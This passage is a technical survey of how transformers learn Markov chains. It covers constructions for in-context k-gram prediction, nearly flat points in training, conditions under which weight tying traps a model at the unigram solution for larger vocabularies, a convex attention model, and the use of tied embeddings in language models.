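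None of these differences explains why extra layers made the mask window narrower. When the weights are small, each layer adds its own evenly weighted average of past symbols to the score. The approximation for the one-layer loss then becomes

$$L\approx H(\pi)-\frac{0.24}{W}\;\mathbf{a}^\top\Big(\sum_{l=1}^{\ell}\mathbf{W}_O^{(l)}\mathbf{W}_V^{(l)}\Big)\mathbf{e},$$

which should make learning slightly faster as $\ell$ grows. Passing information through two attention layers in a row does not improve the signal, because an average of averages gives the previous symbol a weight of only about $2/W^2$, compared with $1/W$ in a single average. But this path comes in addition to the direct ones, so it doesn't explain why deeper models do worse. Layer normalisation or the later stages of training, which the approximation leaves out, may be responsible.

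### What a few layers can represent

Rajaraman and colleagues construct weights that show how two-layer and three-layer models can keep track of up to eight earlier symbols in the in-context task. The weights are designed to implement a rule they call the conditional $k$-gram, which predicts the next symbol by counting what followed each earlier occurrence of the last $k$ symbols in the same order. Because the rule uses $k$ earlier symbols, it is a $(k+1)$-gram predictor in the usual language-modelling terms.

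The task is straightforward for a model with two layers and $k$ heads. Each first-layer head copies the symbol from a different distance, and the second layer compares the resulting lists. A deeper attention-only model, with no layer normalisation or nonlinear feed-forward layers, can do it with one head per layer. The first layer combines each symbol with its neighbour, the second combines two such pairs, and the number of symbols stored at each position keeps doubling until the last layer, which finds matches.

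The paper states that this takes $\lceil\log_2(k+1)\rceil$ layers, but this seems to be one too few. For $k=1$ the formula gives one layer, while the paper's construction for that case has two. Collecting $k+1$ symbols already takes $\lceil\log_2(k+1)\rceil$ layers, and the comparison needs one more. The formula also conflicts with the paper's lower bound for $k=6$ and $k=7$, and adding one layer removes the conflict.

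That lower bound applies to attention-only models with one head per layer whose attention patterns before the last layer depend only on position. If such a model has at most $1+\log_2(k-2)$ layers, its last layer cannot reliably pick out the matching places. This rules out two layers for order 4 and three layers for order 8, yet the trained models succeeded in exactly these cases. They must therefore use the nonlinear parts of the architecture, have early attention that depends on the symbols, or solve the task without an exact match.

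The main construction of Rajaraman and colleagues uses layer normalisation to get by with three layers and one head for every order:

1. The first layer encodes the last $k$ symbols in a single vector by giving them weights 2, 4, 8 and so on, from the newest to the oldest. Layer normalisation then scales the vector to a fixed length.
2. The second layer stores the corresponding vector for the preceding position, because a match has to end just before the symbol that the model wants to copy.
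3. The third layer takes inner products to find the earlier positions whose stored vector equals the current one, and averages the symbols found there.

An example with $k=3$ shows why the normalisation is necessary. If the last three symbols are 1, 1, 0, the newest symbol adds 2 to the 0 entry and the other two add 4 and 8 to the 1 entry, so the code is $(2,12)$. The code for 1, 1, 1 is $(0,14)$. Without normalisation, the inner product of $(2,12)$ with itself is 148, but its inner product with $(0,14)$ is 168, so attention would give the wrong match more weight. After scaling both vectors to length 1, the correct match has an inner product of 1 and the wrong one 0.986. Normalisation loses no information here, since the entries of every code add up to 14 and two different codes therefore can't point in the same direction.

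The margin becomes very small for longer contexts. For $k=8$, the corresponding codes are $(2,508)$ and $(0,510)$, and their normalised inner product is less than 0.00001 below 1. To give the correct match 100 times the weight of this wrong one, the attention layer would have to multiply its inner products by almost 600,000. A proof of what the architecture can represent can use weights this large, but it doesn't show that training finds a similar solution. Trained models may use an encoding that separates the contexts better.

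The two-layer construction in *What One Cannot, Two Can*, by Ekbote and colleagues (2025), also needs only one head per layer. The general theorem shows that two-layer transformers can represent chains of all orders, though a talk on this line of work, *Markov to Laplace*, describes the result as showing that they can learn them. The paper analyses training only for a simplified version of the model on first-order chains, so it does not prove that gradient descent finds the solution for higher orders.

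For one-layer models, Rajaraman and colleagues prove a limit that holds even with layer normalisation and feed-forward layers. To compute the counting rule for $k=3$ on sequences of three symbols with an error of at most $1/(3T)$, a model needs

$$2\beta h+\beta d+2\ge\frac T3,$$

where $T$ is the sequence length, $h$ the number of heads and $\beta$ the number of bits per stored value. For long sequences this requires a very large model. At the lengths in the experiments it excludes little, since with 16 bits, one head and $T=1{,}024$ a vector length of 20 already satisfies it. It also does not apply to fixed-kernel training, where the model has nothing to count.

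### Nearly flat points in in-context training

Models that learn in context often pass through several plateaus during training. Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-Context n-grams with Transformers*, connect these plateaus to the loss landscape. In their setting, the best predictor is an $n$-gram predictor that estimates its probabilities from the sequence. For each $k$ up to $n$, they construct weights with which a simplified transformer computes the $k$-gram estimate. When $k$ is smaller than $n$, the model does not use some symbols that would improve its predictions, but they prove that the gradient of the population loss at these weights still tends to zero as the sequences become longer and the weights larger.

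The general gradient formula, which multiplies prediction errors by derivatives of the score, makes this plausible. Suppose a model makes the best possible prediction from some limited information $S$, such as the current symbol and what followed it earlier. For every value of $S$, its errors then average to zero. If the derivative also depends only on $S$, the product averages to zero as well:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{error}\times\nabla\,\mathrm{logit}\big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{E}\big[\text{error}\mid S\big]\times\nabla\,\mathrm{logit}\Big]=0 .$$

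The unigram solution for a fixed first-order chain satisfies both conditions exactly, with an $S$ that contains no information about the sequence.

In context, both conditions hold only approximately. A frequency estimated from 100 occurrences can have a standard error of up to 0.05, so it is not quite the best prediction from the information it uses. With 10,000 occurrences the maximum error falls to 0.005, so longer sequences bring the gradient closer to zero.

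Large weights matter because softmax never gives a position exactly zero attention. Suppose one position should receive all the attention, and its score exceeds those of the 1,023 others by $c$. At $c=10$ the others still receive about 4 per cent of the attention, and their symbols bring in information beyond $S$. At $c=20$ they receive about two millionths. The derivatives with respect to the attention scores shrink at the same rate, so gradient descent hardly moves attention to other positions.

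Being nearly stationary is a much weaker property than being a local minimum. At finite length and finite weights, the gradient is usually not zero, and there need not be an exact critical point nearby. For instance, $e^{-x}$ flattens as $x$ grows but has no minimum. A small gradient also does not determine the curvature, so the loss may still curve downward in some direction. Small gradients do slow training, though. With a gradient of length 0.001, the loss under gradient flow falls by only one millionth per unit of time. The result therefore helps explain why training pauses but does not imply that it stops permanently.

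Fixed-kernel training can also have nearly flat points. In the general second-order chain from Soltan Mohammadi's experiments, the best prediction from the current symbol alone has a loss of 0.646. If a model makes this prediction while spreading its attention evenly over $W$ symbols, the average that attention computes still contains information about the remaining errors. For wide windows, a direct calculation gives a covariance of about $0.14/W$ between the average and these errors. The loss slopes downward by the same amount in the direction of using the average. At $W=100$ this slope is only 0.0014, so training could stay near 0.646 for a long time even though the point is not critical. The slope is small here because attention is spread too widely, whereas at the points Varre and colleagues construct, it is small because attention is so concentrated.

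## Beyond two symbols: larger vocabularies, other attention models and practical weight tying

For two symbols, the sign of a single covariance determines whether small tied weights trap the model at the unigram solution. A larger vocabulary has a matrix of covariances, and one favourable direction in that matrix is enough for the model to escape. Makkuva and colleagues prove their theorems only for two symbols. The extension below and the three-symbol examples are not in their papers.

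### A criterion for V symbols

Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that symbol $j$ follows symbol $i$, and $\pi_i$ the long-run share of symbol $i$. The model now has an embedding $\mathbf{e}_i$ for each symbol and a bias $b_j$ for each possible next symbol, and softmax turns the $V$ scores into probabilities. Switch off attention and the feed-forward layer and set the position vectors to zero. With tied weights, the score of next symbol $j$ after current symbol $i$ is then

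$$b_j+\langle\mathbf{e}_i,\mathbf{e}_j\rangle .$$

If the embeddings are the rows of a matrix $\mathbf{E}$, their inner products form the matrix $\mathbf{E}\mathbf{E}^\top$. This matrix is symmetric, so the direct path adds the same amount to the score of $j$ after $i$ as to the score of $i$ after $j$. It is also positive semidefinite, meaning it has no negative eigenvalues, which generalizes the fact that $\|\mathbf{e}\|^2$ cannot be negative.

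At $\mathbf{E}=0$ and $b_j=\ln\pi_j$ the model predicts the symbol frequencies. To see what small embeddings do to the loss, compare how often each pair of neighbours occurs with how often it would occur if neighbours were independent:

$$M_{ij}=\pi_iP_{ij}-\pi_i\pi_j,\qquad \mathbf{S}=\tfrac12\big(\mathbf{M}+\mathbf{M}^\top\big).$$

The loss near the unigram solution is then

$$L\approx H(\pi)-\sum_{i,j}M_{ij}\langle\mathbf{e}_i,\mathbf{e}_j\rangle=H(\pi)-\mathrm{tr}\big(\mathbf{E}^\top\mathbf{S}\,\mathbf{E}\big).$$

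Only the symmetrised matrix $\mathbf{S}$ matters, because the inner products are symmetric. If $\mathbf{S}$ has a positive eigenvalue $\lambda$ with unit eigenvector $\mathbf{v}$, then giving each symbol $i$ the embedding $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,v_i\,\mathbf{c}$, for some unit vector $\mathbf{c}$, lowers the loss by about $\lambda\varepsilon$. The unigram solution is then a saddle.

If $\mathbf{S}$ has no positive eigenvalue, the direct path can't beat the unigram loss with any embeddings, however large. This follows from the tangent-line inequality used for two symbols, which turns the approximation above into a lower bound. One eigenvalue is always zero, because making all embeddings equal changes every score by the same amount. If all the others are negative, the resulting increase in loss outweighs small contributions from attention and the feed-forward layer, and the unigram solution is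 a local minimum of the full tied model. As in the binary case, strongly varying position vectors can create a minimum even when $\mathbf{S}$ has a positive eigenvalue, but small starting values make this unlikely unless that eigenvalue is tiny.

Without tying, the inner products become $\langle\mathbf{e}_i,\mathbf{a}_j\rangle$, which can have any pattern of signs. Some choice of these products then lowers the loss whenever $\mathbf{M}$ is not zero, so the untied unigram solution is a saddle for every chain whose neighbouring symbols are dependent.

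### Three chains on three symbols

The first chain never repeats a symbol and otherwise chooses uniformly, so after an A it moves to B or C with probability 1/2 each. All three symbols are equally common. The diagonal entries of $\mathbf{M}$ are $0-\tfrac19=-\tfrac19$ and the others are $\tfrac16-\tfrac19=\tfrac1{18}$, so the eigenvalues are $0$, $-\tfrac16$ and $-\tfrac16$. The unigram solution is a local minimum with a loss of $\ln3\approx1.099$, while the lowest possible loss is $\ln2\approx0.693$. The gap of 0.405 nats is more than eight times the gap in the binary chain $(0.5,0.8)$.

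The tied model can still represent this chain as closely as we like. With pairs of hidden units, the feed-forward layer can add exactly $-2\mathbf{y}_n$, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-u)=u$. This reverses the sign of every direct-path score, so embeddings that point to the corners of a triangle can make repetition as unlikely as required.

The second chain starts at a random symbol and repeats the cycle A, B, C forever. Each symbol determines the next, so the bigram loss is zero. But $\mathbf{S}$ is the same as for the first chain, because symmetrising discards the direction of each transition and keeps only the fact that no symbol follows itself. A tied model that starts close enough to the unigram solution stays at a loss of 1.099.

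In the third chain, A is persistent while B and C tend to follow each other:

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.2&0.2\\0.2&0.1&0.7\\0.2&0.7&0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The symbols are again equally common. The eigenvalue for the contrast between A and the other two symbols is $0.133$, so the unigram solution is a saddle. The eigenvalue for the contrast between B and C is $-0.2$.

| Chain | Eigenvalues of $\mathbf{S}$ other than the fixed zero | Unigram loss | Bigram loss | Unigram solution |
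|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repeats, otherwise uniform | −0.167, −0.167 | 1.099 | 0.693 | Local minimum |
| Fixed cycle A, B, C | −0.167, −0.167 | 1.099 | 0 | Local minimum |
| Persistent A | 0.133, −0.2 | 1.099 | 0.851 | Saddle |

Escape from the saddle in the third chain does not mean that the rest is easy. Under gradient flow from a small start, the embedding of A separates from the other two, while the difference between the embeddings of B and C shrinks. A model that only knows whether the current symbol is A should predict $(0.6,0.2,0.2)$ after an A and $(0.2,0.4,0.4)$ otherwise. This has a loss of 1.020, which closes about a third of the gap. With attention off, the tangent-line inequality at this predictor gives

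$$L(\theta)-1.020\;\ge\;0.1\,\langle\mathbf{e}_B-\mathbf{e}_C,\;\mathbf{z}_B-\mathbf{z}_C\rangle,$$

where $\mathbf{z}_B$ and $\mathbf{z}_C$ are the vectors entering the output layer after a B and after a C. On the direct path the right-hand side is $0.1\,\|\mathbf{e}_B-\mathbf{e}_C\|^2$. The loss therefore cannot fall below 1.020 until the feed-forward layer reverses the difference between B and C, which is the same obstacle as in a binary chain with $p+q>1$. The partial solution is a local minimum when the feed-forward weights are small. Nobody has trained a network on this chain, and the feed-forward weights could grow enough while learning about A to remove the obstacle.

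### How special the binary case is

With two symbols, $\mathbf{S}$ has one eigenvalue besides zero, $2\pi_0\pi_1(1-p-q)$, so a tied model can learn either the whole chain through the direct path or none of it. The unigram solution can be a trap with $V$ symbols only if all $V-1$ of the other eigenvalues are negative or zero.

A rough count shows how restrictive this is. Among chains close to uniform independent draws, with small Gaussian deviations in the transition probabilities, half have the trap for $V=2$, about 15 per cent for $V=3$ and about 2.5 per cent for $V=4$, and the share keeps falling steeply as $V$ grows.

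If symbols from some group are more common after a member of that group than they are overall, $\mathbf{S}$ has a positive eigenvalue. Ordinary text has many groups like this, including digits, and French words in a multilingual corpus. The unigram solution is therefore very probably a saddle for a tied one-layer model of real text. Such a model could still have trouble with finer distinctions, as in the third chain, because most individual words rarely follow themselves.

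The closest published analysis of larger vocabularies is *Training Dynamics of Large State-Transition Models*, which studies models with only the direct path. The untied version predicts $\mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{E}\mathbf{U}^\top)$ and the tied version $\mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}^\top)$, using vectors whose dimension is smaller than the vocabulary size $V$. The paper proves that gradient descent with added noise and weight decay learns accurate predictions from random initialization. For the untied model, a dimension of about $\sqrt V$ is enough to remove more than seven eighths of the uniform predictor's excess loss, provided the logarithms of the transition probabilities have a simple low-rank structure.

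The tied guarantee applies only to chains that the tied model can represent exactly, so it excludes the non-repeating chain even if we allow rare repeats. This restriction also rules out the trap. If some embeddings $\mathbf{Y}$ reproduce the chain, their loss is below that of the uniform prediction at $\mathbf{X}=0$, and the tangent-line inequality then forces the corresponding symmetrised matrix to have a positive eigenvalue. (The model has no biases and its loss weights all current symbols equally, so this matrix uses $1/V$ in place of $\pi_i$.)

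In the paper's main experiments, with vocabularies of 64 to 256 symbols, the untied model passed the seven-eighths mark in all 135 runs and the tied model in 120. The 15 failures all used the smallest vectors, of length 8. But tying helped when training omitted a quarter of the symbols as inputs. The tied model still removed over 96 per cent of the excess loss on those symbols, because it had learned their embeddings from their appearances as outputs, while the untied model removed almost none. The seven-eighths mark is measured against uniform guessing, however, so a unigram predictor could also score well on a chain with very unequal symbol frequencies.

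### An attention model with a convex loss

Ildiz, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From Self-Attention to Markov Models*, study a model whose loss has no bad local minima. It has one attention layer and no feed-forward layer or skip connection. The embeddings are fixed, and training changes only the matrix $\mathbf{W}$ that combines queries and keys. The probability of each next token is the total attention on that token's occurrences in the input, so the model can only predict tokens that appear there.

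Ildiz and colleagues show that this model is equivalent to what they call a context-conditioned Markov chain. It starts from an ordinary transition matrix with entries $\pi_{ij}$ and reweights each row by the frequencies $m_j$ of the tokens in the input:

$$\Pr(\text{next}=j\mid\text{current}=i,\ \text{input})=\frac{m_j\,\pi_{ij}}{\sum_k m_k\,\pi_{ik}} .$$

Suppose the input is 1, 2, 1 and the row for token 1 is $(0.2,0.3,0.5)$. The frequencies are $(\tfrac23,\tfrac13,0)$, so the next token is 1 with probability 0.57 and 2 with probability 0.43. Token 3 has probability zero, although it is the most likely next token in the unweighted chain.

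The loss is convex because every occurrence of a token receives the same attention score, which makes the log loss the logarithm of a sum of exponentials minus a term that is linear in $\mathbf{W}$. The minimum is unique, within the part of $\mathbf{W}$ that affects the predictions, if the training inputs cover enough combinations of tokens. For each token $k$, link two tokens if they occur together in an input that ends in $k$. The resulting graph has to be connected for every $k$. In self-attention the final token belongs to every such input, so it is enough that each token occurs in some input ending in $k$. If the data come from a model of the same kind, gradient descent from $\mathbf{W}=0$ converges to the true weights. With $n$ independent examples and $K$ tokens, the excess loss is of order $K^2/n$, up to a logarithmic factor.

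Ildiz and colleagues describe their main assumption as a slightly stronger form of weight tying. It requires linearly independent embeddings and an output matrix $\mathbf{C}$ with $\mathbf{C}\mathbf{E}^\top=\mathbf{I}$, so each output vector responds only to its own token. In the binary transformer, the unigram solution is a critical point because the trained embedding and output vector vanish together. Here both are fixed, so they cannot vanish. At $\mathbf{W}=0$ the model spreads its attention evenly and predicts the token frequencies in the input, which is the in-context unigram prediction, but the gradient there is zero only if this prediction is already optimal. The fixed embeddings therefore prevent the unigram solution from being a suboptimal critical point, and reading probabilities directly from the attention weights makes the whole loss convex.

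A calculation outside the paper shows that the same model can learn even the chain that traps the tied transformer. In a long sequence from $(0.5,0.8)$, the frequencies $m_j$ settle near 0.615 and 0.385. The model compensates for these frequencies if each $\pi_{ij}$ is proportional to the true transition probability from $i$ to $j$ divided by $m_j$, which gives the rows $(0.385,0.615)$ and $(0.714,0.286)$. The loss is convex in $\mathbf{W}$ for this data too, as long as both symbols have already appeared, so a switching factor above 1 causes no difficulty.

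The analysis assumes that the embeddings have at least as many dimensions as there are tokens, which is unrealistic for large vocabularies. Ildiz and colleagues expect that relaxing this assumption may make the problem non-convex.

Their results change when all the training data come from a single sequence that the model generates by feeding its outputs back in. Frequent tokens gain weight and become more frequent still. In a simulation with six tokens and 500 steps, one token came to dominate the sequence, or two when the researchers prevented tokens from following themselves. For two tokens, suppose the unweighted chain picks the weaker one with probability $p<\tfrac12$ whatever the current token. Its expected share after $t$ steps eventually falls below

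$$t^{-\left(1-\frac{p}{1-p}\right)} .$$

For $p=0.4$ this is about 5 per cent after 10,000 steps, and for $p=0.25$ about 0.2 per cent. The weaker token keeps reappearing indefinitely, but learning its row of the transition matrix also requires seeing it follow itself many times. An informal argument in the paper suggests that this happens only finitely often when $p\le\tfrac13$, so even an infinitely long sequence would not reveal the true probabilities. The simulations are consistent with a change near that value. This failure comes from missing data, unlike that of the binary transformer, which occurs even with unlimited data. Ildiz and colleagues offer the collapse as an explanation for repetitive text from language models.

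### Weight tying in language models

Press and Wolf proposed weight tying in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (2016), at about the same time as Inan and colleagues. According to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), Press and Wolf based their case on experiments with recurrent networks, the usual language models of the time.

The saving in parameters matters most in small models. In the 70-million-parameter version of Pythia, a family of open models, the two embedding matrices hold 73 per cent of all parameters, and tying would remove one of the two matrices. In the 2.8-billion-parameter version, they hold about 9 per cent.

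Open models from 2024 and 2025 follow this pattern. The Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters tie their embeddings, and those with 8 billion or more do not. Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and SmolLM2 also use tying, while Llama 3, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and DeepSeek-V3 keep the matrices separate.

The first evidence that weight tying has drawbacks came from encoders, which read a whole text at once instead of predicting the next token. In *Rethinking embedding coupling in pre-trained language models*, Chung, Févry and colleagues (2020) used separate matrices, which let them shrink the input embeddings of multilingual models and put the freed parameters into other layers. This greatly improved results on language-understanding tasks. A larger output matrix also helped, even though they discarded it after pretraining. They attribute this benefit to the last layers specialising less in the pretraining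 task.

In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B, a next-token prediction model with one billion parameters. They fitted the best linear map between the matrices, then measured the cosine similarity of corresponding token vectors. The tied matrix was more similar to the untied output matrix (0.719) than to the untied input matrix (0.525). When they trained a tied model from scratch, about 70 per cent of the gradient on the shared matrix came from its output role during the first 1,000 steps. In the binary transformer, the two roles contribute equally near the unigram solution when the position vectors are zero.

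This imbalance appears to harm the input side. Lopardo and colleagues trained a simple translator to predict the model's final output from its early layers, and the remaining error at the input was about 9.2 bits for the tied model and 7.0 for the untied one. Multiplying the input gradients by five made the shared matrix slightly more like an input matrix but did not consistently improve performance. The evidence is limited because each setting had only one training run, the two OLMo models were trained on different versions of the data, and later layers may make up for the weaker early ones.

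*Representational Capacity* (2026) reports that a token's input and output vectors are largely orthogonal in untied models, so the direct path hardly changes the score for repeating the current token. Lopardo and colleagues likewise found average cosine similarities of 0.012 and −0.001 between these vectors in two untied models before any alignment. Tying makes this similarity 1, so the direct path favours repetition, as in the binary transformer. A network with many layers has many ways to overcome this preference.

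No known study shows a large language model stuck at the unigram solution because of weight tying. GPT-2 and the smaller Qwen3 models have tied weights and use context. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) measured how the final loss depends on the learning rate and found very similar results with and without tying. A widespread trap would have left the tied models with much higher losses. Besides the persistent groups of tokens in real text and the help from depth, GPT-2's lack of an output bias may matter. Without that bias, zero embeddings produce a uniform prediction, so the model needs nonzero embeddings to represent token frequencies. The point where the binary theorem places the local minimum is then no longer a unigram solution.
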